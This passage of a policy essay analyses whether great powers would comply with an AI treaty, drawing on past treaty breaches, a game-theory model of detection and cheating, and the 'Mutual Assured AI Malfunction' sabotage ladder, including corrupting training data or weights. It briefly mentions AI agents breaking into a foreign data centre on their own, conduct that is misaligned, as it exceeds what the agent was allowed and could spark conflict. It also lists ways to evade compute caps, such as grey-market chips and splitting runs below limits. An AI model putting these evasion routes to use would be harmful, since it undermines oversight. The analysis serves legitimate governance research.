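Informal pressure is even harder for a judge to correct. When China joined the World Trade Organization, it promised not to make foreign investors hand over technology to win approval. Venable's *USTR Issues Updated Section 301 Report on China* (2018) reports that the US Trade Representative found officials still using ownership limits to demand technology, even after China had relaxed some of those limits. Tax Notes' *China's Unfair Trade Practices Continue, U.S. Finds* quotes the same office as complaining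 that China "largely denied there were problems". China passed a law against forced transfers in 2019, but an official can still hint in a meeting that a transfer is expected.

The American record on trade rulings is no better. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled that the tariffs the United States had imposed over these complaints were illegal. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges.

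An AI agreement that required each party to pass a law or set up a regulator would therefore be easy for China to satisfy and hard for others to judge. A rule about a measurable result, such as the number of chips at a site, would be harder to comply with only on paper.

### The award that China refused

China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. The convention makes arbitration compulsory for many disputes but lets states exclude some subjects. In 2006 China excluded sea boundaries, historic titles and military activities. When the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea in 2013, China said the dispute was really about boundaries and the ownership of islands, and refused to take part.

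The tribunal disagreed about most of the claims. On 12 July 2016 it ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea, and that it had violated Philippine rights. Under the convention, such an award is final and binds even a party that did not take part. China called the award null and void, and its coast guard has continued to block Philippine vessels, sometimes with water cannon.

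Xi also made a more informal promise about these waters on the day of the cyber pledge. Standing beside Obama, he said China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands, where it was building artificial islands. American officials said that by 2018 China had put missiles on three of them. Beijing replied that defensive equipment on its own territory was not militarisation, and because Xi had not defined the word, nobody could prove he had broken his promise.

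The Chinese state made this decision openly, in a dispute its leaders regard as a matter of sovereignty. The United States behaved similarly when Nicaragua took it to the International Court of Justice for arming rebels and mining the country's harbours. It walked out of the case, and after the court ruled in 1986 that it had broken international law, it vetoed a UN resolution calling on it to comply. It has never joined the law of the sea convention. An AI treaty that let a tribunal rule on the conduct of either country's armed forces would probably fail in the same way, if either agreed to it at all.

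### Nuclear promises

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and promised not to help other countries obtain nuclear weapons, though it had already given Pakistan a great deal of such help. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Chinese officials said the leadership had not known about the sale, and the US government decided it had no proof that they had. In May 1996 China publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were not under international inspection. It then introduced export controls, and in 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports. China's conduct improved after outsiders exposed the sale, although other supplier countries still object to some of the reactors it has built in Pakistan.

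In 1996 China signed the treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. Like the United States, it has not ratified the treaty, which is not in force. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had tried to muffle such tests by setting off the explosions in large underground cavities. China denied the accusation and said Washington was looking for an excuse to resume its own testing.

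The organisation that monitors the test ban said its stations had recorded two very small tremors twelve seconds apart that day, but they were too weak for it to establish their cause. Its network can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. If the treaty were in force, members could ask for inspectors to visit the site. The accusation remains unproven, so it is weak evidence of how China treats agreements.

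### Orders from Beijing or failures below it

The state's role differs across these cases. Beijing itself rejected the South China Sea award. Private companies made and used the CFC-11, and there is no evidence that the central government wanted them to. The hacking falls between these two. FireEye found a mix of soldiers, officials, contractors, patriotic amateurs and criminals, and doubted that the state directed or supported them all equally.

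Whether the government ordered a violation or lost control of its companies makes little difference to whether China has broken a treaty. The Montreal Protocol, for example, limits production in a country, whoever is responsible for it. But the remedy depends on which of the two happened. A government that has lost control of its companies can use foreign evidence to find the violators, whereas one that ordered the violation will try to discredit the evidence. China's first response to the CFC-11 findings included some of both reactions, so an early denial doesn't reveal much about who was responsible.

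Compliance is often weakest among local officials. Beijing sets the rules, but local governments enforce most of them, and their leaders have long won promotion mainly by attracting investment and raising output. During a national anti-smog campaign from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong understated emissions, disabled air monitors and delayed enforcement until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Scientists later traced the CFC-11 to the same two provinces.

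AI could create similar temptations. Cities and provinces compete for laboratories and data centres. Anhui has backed the speech-technology company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built a large cloud-computing industry. Local officials who depended on such a company might warn it before an inspection or accept false records. The company could buy chips on the grey market, or train several models that each stayed below a legal limit and combine them afterwards. Its own compliance department would be unlikely to stop this. In 2023 security researchers found that the shopping app of Pinduoduo, one of China's largest retailers, had exploited flaws in Android phones to collect data and interfere with rival apps.

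A violation could come from a local failure or an order from Beijing, and which is more likely depends on how many chips the treaty allows at one site. A site with 100,000 chips needs a lot of land and a large power connection from a state-owned grid company. The central government could hardly overlook it for long, so a secret site of that size would probably have Beijing's approval. A city could hide 1,000 chips from both Beijing and foreigners. MIRI's draft treaty would cover groups far smaller than 1,000 chips, and enforcing it across China would be much like looking for illegal foam factories.

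For autonomous weapons, the main risk is deliberate violation by China's leaders. The armed forces answer to a Communist Party commission that Xi chairs. A commander might bend a rule about human approval in battle, but software that let thousands of drones choose their own targets would need a decision by the leadership.

Beijing's incentive to comply could also weaken after it signed. China still depends on foreign equipment to make advanced chips, and a dispute could cut off its supply. If China became self-sufficient, that threat would lose its force. Even if it had signed in good faith, it could find the commitment inconvenient ten years later, as the United States has with some of its own.

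### What Beijing's domestic AI rules show

China has more experience of regulating AI companies than the United States does. Since August 2023, a company that offers a text or image generator to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register the service if it could influence public opinion. Under technical guidance from 2024, the company must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. When the company tests the model on a random sample of at least 300 of these, the model must refuse at least 95%. Hundreds of services have registered. Beijing can clearly make even its largest AI companies test their models and change how the models behave before release.

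But the rules mainly protect political control. They exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a laboratory can train a very large model without registering it. Neither China nor the United States has a general cap on training compute. The registration system is good evidence that Beijing could enforce a limit on AI, but Beijing has not yet tried to enforce one that would slow its leading laboratories.

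Enforcement also tends to come in campaigns that depend on the leadership's priorities at the time. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. Regulators could act just as quickly against an AI laboratory, but a treaty could not rely on them to do so, because they are not independent of the party leadership and would act only if it wanted them to.

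Verification may not require Chinese agencies to be independent of the government. International inspectors visit some of China's civil nuclear plants and work with agencies that answer to the government, but their findings are useful because they can count and measure the material themselves. An AI treaty could similarly ask Beijing for access to declared data centres and for records that foreigners can check. Inspectors sent from Beijing would be more useful than local ones, as the smog and CFC-11 campaigns showed. They would protect other countries against cheating by companies and provinces. If the Chinese leadership itself decided to cheat, other countries would need evidence that it did not control.

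## What would happen to a state that broke the agreement?

If other countries had evidence that China, Russia or the United States had deliberately broken an AI treaty, no court could make the violator stop, and no international police force could shut down its data centres. Other states would have to penalise the violator themselves, and the threat of penalties would deter cheating only if they came before the cheater had gained too much.

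### Why no court can compel a great power

An international court can generally judge a dispute over a treaty only if the states involved have consented (Chayes and Chayes, *On Compliance*, 1993). China, Russia and the United States all reject the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, but they can still accept its jurisdiction in a particular treaty, including one on AI.

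Even then, the court can rule only on what the treaty covers. In March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, relying on the Genocide Convention, which both countries had ratified. Russia ignored the order. Two years later the court decided that the convention gave it no power to judge Russia's use of force.

The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise military action, but Russia, China and the United States are permanent members, and each can veto these measures even when it is the accused. Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine the day after the invasion began. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, can find a violation but cannot punish it, and has to refer the case to the Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Council did impose sanctions on Iran after such a referral. An AI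 inspectorate built on the same model could get similar help against a small country, but not against Russia, China or the United States, the three states that matter most.

Negotiators have sometimes found a way around a veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return thirty days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China called the step invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions. A similar clause in an AI treaty could legally permit other states to punish a great power but could not force them to.

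### When restraint pays

The simplest response to a breach is for the other parties to stop complying too. States often do this in stages. After Russia suspended its participation in New START, the United States withheld its own data and then, in June 2023, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

The threat of such a response deters cheating only if other states detect the cheating soon enough. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has dominated research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In this model, institutions help states cooperate by revealing who is complying.

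Suppose two states choose in every round whether to restrain their AI programmes or race. Each gets 3 points a round if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races secretly while the other holds back gets 5. The numbers are again invented. If the other state discovers the cheating after *n* rounds, both race from then on.

Governments usually care less about the future than about the present. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low if leaders are impatient, or if they expect the agreement to collapse soon anyway. Restraint is then worth

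3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

Cheating brings 5 points for *n* rounds and 1 point in every round after that, which is worth

[5(1 − δⁿ) + δⁿ] ÷ (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δⁿ, or δⁿ ≥ 0.5. The second column of the table shows the smallest δ that satisfies this condition. The other two columns each change one assumption.

| Rounds before detection | Both race after detection | The cheater also loses 1 point a round after detection | The cheater has a 30% chance of a decisive lead |
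|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

If detection takes one round, even a government that values the next round half as much as this one will keep the agreement. If detection takes four rounds, the government has to value the next round at least 84% as much as this one. The length of a round therefore matters. A secret training run might take a month, while an accusation, an inspection and an argument over the evidence could take a year.

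Quick detection also deters cheating more than heavy penalties do. If inspectors cut the delay from four rounds to two, the discount factor δ needed for compliance falls from 0.84 to 0.71. If detection still took four rounds, other states would need sanctions that took 4 points from the cheater in every later round to get the same result, which is more than the value of mutual restraint.

A threat of permanent punishment is hard to believe, because the injured state would also drop from 3 points to 1 and would be tempted to forgive. If both sides instead returned to restraint after racing for two rounds, the δ needed to deter cheating would rise from 0.50 to 0.62 with immediate detection. Permanent punishment is also dangerous when inspectors make mistakes. If they made a false accusation in one round out of twenty, the agreement would last only twenty rounds on average, even if nobody cheated.

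The model's most serious omission is that it lets the injured state catch up. If a few months' lead in AI allowed the cheater to disable its rival's networks or automate its own research, there might be no later rounds in which to punish it. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the lead has become decisive by the time of detection, and that the cheater then keeps getting 5 points a round. The condition becomes

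δⁿ × (1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5

If *q* is above one half, no amount of patience can sustain the agreement. If dominance is worth 9 points a round instead of 5, the agreement fails once *q* exceeds one quarter. A government's belief that a short lead could be decisive is enough to make the agreement fail, even if the belief is wrong, and some leaders speak as if they hold it.

There is no good evidence yet that a few months' lead would be decisive. Companies have so far tended to match one another's models fairly quickly, and a military advantage also depends on factories, training and weapons that take years to build. But AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which could widen a lead. Ordinary penalties would therefore be most useful in the early years of a treaty, or for breaches that bring small gains.

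### Sanctions, lost benefits and exposure

Russia's experience since 2022 is the largest recent test of sanctions on a great power. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut major Russian banks off from the main international payment-messaging network and banned exports of chips and other technology to Russia. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by less than 2%, then grew by around 4% in each of the next two years, largely because of war spending. Growth slowed sharply in 2025.

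Sanctions made Russia's war in Ukraine more expensive. After the United States threatened foreign banks with sanctions in December 2023, many Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia, and Russian companies had to pay middlemen for parts they had once bought directly. But Russia did not withdraw its forces, and investigators kept finding Western components in its missiles and drones. Western leaders had threatened severe sanctions before the invasion, but Russia invaded anyway. Putin may have doubted that they would follow through, or expected to win before the sanctions hurt.

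China would be harder to punish than Russia because its economy is more than eight times as large and other countries depend on what it makes. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and several carmakers had to halt production lines for lack of magnets made from them. The two governments then agreed to a series of truces. If the United States broke the agreement, few of its allies would want to punish the country that defends them and supplies most of their AI chips. China could restrict rare earth exports again, though its own exporters would lose some sales. Russia has little economic leverage over the United States.

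A treaty can also deter violations by offering benefits that a violator would lose. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart, the OPCW, help their members with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry. An AI agreement could offer access to chips, computing power or safety research. In the model, losing a benefit worth 1 point a round deters exactly as much as a sanction that takes away 1 point, and the other members can withhold a benefit without the violator's cooperation. But they have to keep control of the benefit. They can stop future deliveries of chips, for example, but they can't take back a technique that the violator has already learned.

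Suspending a state's rights inside an organisation is a much weaker penalty. The OPCW's members took away Syria's vote in 2021 after inspectors found that its air force had used chemical weapons. President Bashar al-Assad's government still hadn't fully accounted for its chemical weapons when it fell, for other reasons, in 2024.

Publicly exposing a breach demands little of other states, and it sometimes works. The United States spent years confronting the Soviet Union, sometimes at the highest level, over a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty on missile defences. Chayes and Chayes recount that Washington made progress on future arms agreements conditional on a solution, but stayed in the treaty throughout. Moscow eventually admitted the breach. It wanted those future agreements, so the Americans had something to bargain with. Russia wanted much less from Britain in 2018, and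 when Britain exposed the Salisbury poisoning, Moscow only denied responsibility.

Publicly accusing a violator is most likely to work if the violator still wants something from its accusers. An accusation of secret AI training would need evidence that other countries could check, and intelligence agencies often refuse to publish theirs.

### Threatening sabotage

If the violator could gain a decisive lead before sanctions took effect, other states might try to stop its AI project directly. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, expect states to do this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that without "the threat of force" states will break AI treaties, because each will fear that the other is working in secret.

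Their alternative is a stalemate that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the others with AI would expect rivals to disable its project, whether they feared that it would succeed or that it would lose control of the system. It would therefore not try. The paper sets out a ladder of possible attacks:

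- Espionage: a rival reads the developers' messages and learns what they are building.
- Covert sabotage: hackers or insiders corrupt the training data or the model's weights, or make chips fail more often.
- Open cyberattacks: the rival disables a data centre's cooling or power supply.
- Physical attacks: missiles or explosives destroy data centres or the power plants that supply them. The paper calls these "likely unnecessary".
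- Wider hostilities: the rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be fairly easy. Large data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and burying them would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary failure.

That cover also weakens the threat, because a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will fix the fault and carry on without learning that anyone has punished it. Covert sabotage can delay a project, but it deters the next one only if the victim at least suspects what happened. An attacker that reveals itself risks retaliation and usually loses its access to the target's systems. Victims could also blame the wrong party. If an AI agent broke into a foreign data centre by itself, as agents did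 at Hugging Face, the owner could mistake it for an attack by a rival government.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible strategies, concludes that the stalemate would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it. It cites as precedents the cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes and the Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime atomic research. None of these targets could then reach the attacker's homeland with nuclear weapons, except possibly North Korea in later years. The results were also limited. The Stuxnet computer worm broke roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran soon replaced them.

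In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors had been visiting those sites. The attack damaged Iran's nuclear programme but left outsiders knowing less about what remained. China or Russia could retaliate far more heavily than Iran did, and also expel inspectors.

Better defences could make the threat of sabotage more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for cooperation over racing, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile attacks would be the only threat left. A rival would then have to choose between a strike that might start a war and accepting whatever the project produced.

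Russia also has less to lose from sabotage than the United States or China. It could sabotage their data centres but has few of its own, so they would have to threaten something else. Sabotage would do even less to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, because an army can install illegal software on drones across a battlefield, leaving no single project to attack.

Threatening sabotage could support an agreement but is a poor substitute for one. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat stabilises the situation without lengthy treaty negotiations, but they also want states to explain the steps by which they would escalate, promise not to fortify data centres, and use the threat of attack to obtain inspections. The governments involved would still have to agree on what counted as a dangerous project and how to recognise one. Otherwise, a state would see an attack meant as enforcement as the start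 of a war.

### Do states keep treaties because of penalties?

Most treaties work without threats of this kind. Chayes and Chayes argue that states tend to keep their agreements because governments negotiate terms they can accept. Officials then follow the rules by routine, since recalculating every decision would take too much work, and many officials also feel bound by the law. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and they treat this tendency as a reasonable working assumption, not a finding.

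In their view, most apparent violations are not deliberate. A treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or skill to control its companies, or the required changes may take time. In such cases, better reporting, technical help and talks would achieve more than punishment. They also say a treaty can survive some breaches, much as most American police forces tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit.

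Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that high compliance may show only that states choose easy treaties. They compare this with a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to simpler music. Judging a treaty therefore requires knowing how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, which Downs and colleagues call its depth.

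Their own model is also a repeated game, about tariffs. As a treaty requires deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperation. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, sustaining a 5% tariff cut takes only two rounds of punishment, while even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The violator has to lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, whether or not that loss matches the harm to the victim.

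The early nuclear agreements, which required little restraint, fit this account. The 1972 limits froze the number of land-based missile launchers at about the existing level, and the 1979 SALT II treaty would have let the number of warheads and bombs grow by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty required more restraint, and countries cheated on it more. It allowed aircraft carriers converted from other warships to weigh up to 33,000 tons, but two American ones were closer to 36,000. Japan broke the rules more seriously and often in secret. In trade, governments strengthened penalties as their commitments grew deeper. The World Trade Organization can authorise retaliation unless every member objects, whereas under the previous system the accused government could block it.

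Downs and colleagues have more trouble explaining the missile treaties of 1987 and 1991, which required deep cuts but contained little formal enforcement. They answer that the Soviet political system was changing, so the old Soviet arms programme is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. This may be true, but it makes their theory hard to disprove, because no one can observe what would have happened without a treaty.

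The two accounts probably describe different kinds of breach. The illegal foam factories in China resembled the failures Chayes and Chayes describe, and better information helped Beijing close them. According to the American evidence, Russia deliberately developed its banned cruise missile to escape an inconvenient limit, so technical assistance would not have helped. A cap on training compute would face both problems, but the greater danger would come from a government that believed it could gain a decisive lead, because help with record-keeping would not change its mind.

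Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the effects of treaties across the whole field in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Over ten years, they searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, as Steven Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group. They found 224 studies that used statistics to estimate a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, and these covered 53 treaties, according to an interview in the science magazine Nautilus. The team converted the results to a common scale, then compared treaties by subject and design.

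*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, describes a review in which trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The combined results for treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime matters showed no significant effect in the intended direction. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's institutions, was the only design choice linked to better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

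These findings are a reason to doubt an AI treaty that requires only reporting, but they are less relevant to a US–China deal with inspectors, because the review covered only treaties among more than two countries. It therefore left out New START and the other two-party nuclear agreements. A treaty may also show no measurable effect because there were too few good studies. And states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case enforcement clauses would accompany good results without causing them. Poirier and Hoffman go further than their evidence when they conclude that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. A duty to report AI accidents, for example, could be useful without penalties if both sides wanted the information.

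### Why should Moscow and Beijing trust Washington?

Russia and China would also have to consider what would happen if the United States stopped complying. It has left several major security agreements this century, but a state that withdraws under a treaty's exit clause does not breach the treaty, as it would if it stayed in and secretly did what the treaty forbids. Chayes and Chayes note that such a withdrawal may still weaken the wider system.

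| Agreement | How the United States left | Was it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Gave six months' notice in December 2001 | No: the treaty allowed withdrawal |
| Iran nuclear deal | Withdrew in May 2018 and restored sanctions | Not of a treaty: Washington regarded the deal as non-binding, though critics said it violated the UN resolution that endorsed it |
| Open Skies Treaty | Gave six months' notice in May 2020 | No: the treaty allowed withdrawal, though Congress had required earlier notice at home |

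The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles so that neither Washington nor Moscow could hope to attack first and then block the retaliation. President George W. Bush withdrew from it, saying it prevented the United States from building defences against states such as North Korea. The withdrawal was lawful, but it removed a limit that Moscow had relied on for thirty years. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, and the day after it took effect Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a nuclear treaty that had never entered into force. In 2018 he presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences.

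The Iran deal is the worst of the three precedents for American credibility. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew, arguing that the deal was too weak and ignored Iran's missiles and regional conflicts. But IAEA inspectors had found Iran in compliance, and Wasil and colleagues note that it kept complying for a time after the Americans left. It began to exceed the limits as sanctions tightened. Russia and China, both participants in the deal, saw that a state could keep its promises and still lose the benefits after an American election.

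The Open Skies Treaty let its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left the treaty, blaming Russian violations that included limits on flights over the Kaliningrad region. Many European governments shared the complaint but wanted to stay in the treaty. Russia left a year later. The INF Treaty had ended in a similar dispute in 2019.

On this evidence, the United States is more likely to abandon an AI treaty openly than to break it in secret. In the repeated game, an open exit is much less dangerous than secret cheating because the other side can start racing the same day. The state that leaves gets no head start, so it gains only if its interests have changed. The Soviet Union's secret biological programme gave it a head start of years.

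An open American exit could still hurt China badly. American companies have far more chips and could start large training runs as soon as the notice expired, while China might have spent its years under the treaty holding back its own laboratories. Washington would have similar reason to worry about a Chinese exit if the treaty had let China catch up. North Korea built up its nuclear technology while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later.

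Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring a longer notice period, during which inspectors would stay on site and idle chips would remain under seal. They could also make each side's concessions small and simultaneous, so that neither gave up much before the other did the same. But a government determined to leave could break the seals before the notice period ended, and the other side would then have to rely on the penalties described above.

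American law gives only limited assurance that the United States would stay in a treaty. Joining one requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop President Jimmy Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. In 2023 Congress passed a law that bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way, although no court has decided whether such a law is constitutional.

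## Which AI rules would these states have reason to keep?

Penalties are weak against a great power, so an AI rule is more likely to last if each government would want to keep it anyway. Four tests help to judge this: whether each power gains from its own restraint, whether others can see a breach, how much a secret cheater would gain, and whether the rule could survive a crisis. Two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union do well on all four. Both regulated how the rivals behaved towards each other, without limiting weapons.

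### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took nearly twelve hours to reach President John F. Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave each side time to translate and think. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither leader had to use the link or tell the truth on it.

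The hotline was useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Washington told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate, so that Soviet forces nearby would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt. In December 1979, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan and killed the leader of its government. President Carter used the link to protest against the invasion, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that that government had asked for the troops.

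Brezhnev's answer broke no rule, and the link stayed open. Both governments had reason to maintain it because either might one day need to explain something urgently. A government that let its end fail would have gained nothing, and the other would have noticed within an hour because the operators exchanged test messages hourly.

### Rules for warships

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed one another at sea. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, recounts that in May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew close to an American aircraft carrier several times, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Naval staffs negotiated it in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to the talks being practical and removed from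 politics.

The agreement is binding, and its rules are specific enough for a captain to follow. Ships must stay clear of one another. They may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights on its bridge. A ship shadowing another must keep a safe distance, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on information about incidents, and the two sides meet every year to review them. The first review found that the rules did too little to protect civilian ships, so a 1973 protocol banned simulated attacks against them too.

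Within two years incidents fell from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer. He says the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with 40 incidents. Relations were also improving generally, so the agreement doesn't explain the whole decline. But during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when the United States raised its nuclear alert level, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships operated in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

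The rules suited both navies. A captain who avoids a collision protects his own ship, and the other crew can see any breach. Buzzing a destroyer also brings no lasting military advantage. The annual meetings, which continued when relations were bad, allowed admirals to complain in private. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made low passes over the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The two navies still reaffirmed the agreement in Naples that June, Stars and Stripes (2016) reported, and they met again in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). The agreement did not stop Russian pilots from taking risks, but it gave the US Navy a rule to cite when it complained to Russian admirals.

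### Why the United States and China have done worse

The United States and China signed a maritime safety agreement in January 1998, but it only set up consultations. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, and China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. The two sides held a special meeting under the 1998 agreement in September, five months after the crew went home.

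The two governments later set up a telephone link between their defence ministries and, in 2014, agreed on detailed but non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Neither helped much in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day. China declined, and its defence ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had already cut off several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It did not agree to restore them until November 2023.

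Russia kept its hotline open through bad relations, whereas China has treated military contact as something it can withdraw in protest. One reason is that American planes and ships patrol near China's coast, while Chinese ones rarely come near California. Rules that made encounters at sea safer would mostly benefit the United States, and China would lose a way to discourage the patrols.

Pedrozo, who advised the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, opposed copying the 1972 agreement for China. He argued that the United States and China disagree about whether foreign forces may gather intelligence within 200 nautical miles of a coast. He added that a navy-to-navy agreement would leave out much of the harassment. In March 2009, for example, two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag a cable that the American surveillance ship Impeccable was towing. These objections still have some merit, but his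 worry that an agreement would give a weak Chinese navy undeserved status is outdated, since China now has more warships than the United States.

The risk from AI accidents would be more mutual than the risk from encounters off Hainan, because an agent from either country could damage networks in the other. But companies run most of the agents, so a rule that covered only armed forces would repeat the problem of the cargo ships. The two sides did at least keep their dispute over chip export controls out of the discussion when Bessent proposed an incident alert to Chinese officials in New York in September 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

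### Six candidate rules

The table applies the four tests to six possible rules. The last column is a judgement about whether the states would keep each rule if they agreed to it.

| Rule | Does each gain from its own restraint? | Can others see a breach? | What would a secret cheater gain? | Would it survive a crisis? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report AI incidents that cross a border | Yes, if an accident could look like an attack | Often, if the victim can trace the agent | Little | Perhaps, if both sides answer | Likely to keep for serious harm |
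| Keep people in control of nuclear launch | Yes | Hardly | Little, unless leaders fear a surprise attack | Probably | Likely to keep, though nobody could prove it |
| Share methods and results of safety tests | Somewhat | Only whether something arrived | Some: it could learn without giving | Either side could suspend it | Likely for methods, unlikely for results |
| No AI attacks on nuclear command systems | Yes, in peacetime | Sometimes, perhaps years later | A great deal in a war | Doubtful | Likely to refrain from sabotage in peacetime, but not from spying |
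| Limit autonomous weapons that target people | Little, for an army at war | Sometimes, from captured weapons | A useful advantage in battle | Not during a ground war | Unlikely for Russia, possible for the other two in peacetime |
| Cap the size of training runs | Only if it fears the technology itself | Large runs, yes | Possibly a decisive lead | No | Unlikely at present |

Of these rules, incident reporting is the most similar to the naval agreement. A government that explains an accident quickly may avoid retaliation for an attack it never ordered. Governments would have less reason to report near misses that nobody abroad had noticed, so a duty to report them would probably fail.

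Leaders gain nothing by letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, except perhaps if they expect to be killed before they can give the order. The Soviet Union feared this and built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch orders to missiles after an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. A government with the same fear might want to replace the officers with software, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out. Russia could still join the Lima commitment. According to The Korea Times, China's foreign minister said after the Shenzhen summit that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level.

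A ban on attacking nuclear command systems has a partial precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. An intruder in such a system could cause a panic even if it was only spying, so both sides benefit from restraint. The benefit shrinks once war looks likely, because disabling the other side's command could then save millions of lives at home. To keep that option, a state would have to get into the networks beforehand. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to disrupt them in a conflict. China denies this. The United States also commands some conventional forces through the same satellites and networks as its nuclear ones, so an attacker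 in a conventional war could break the ban without meaning to.

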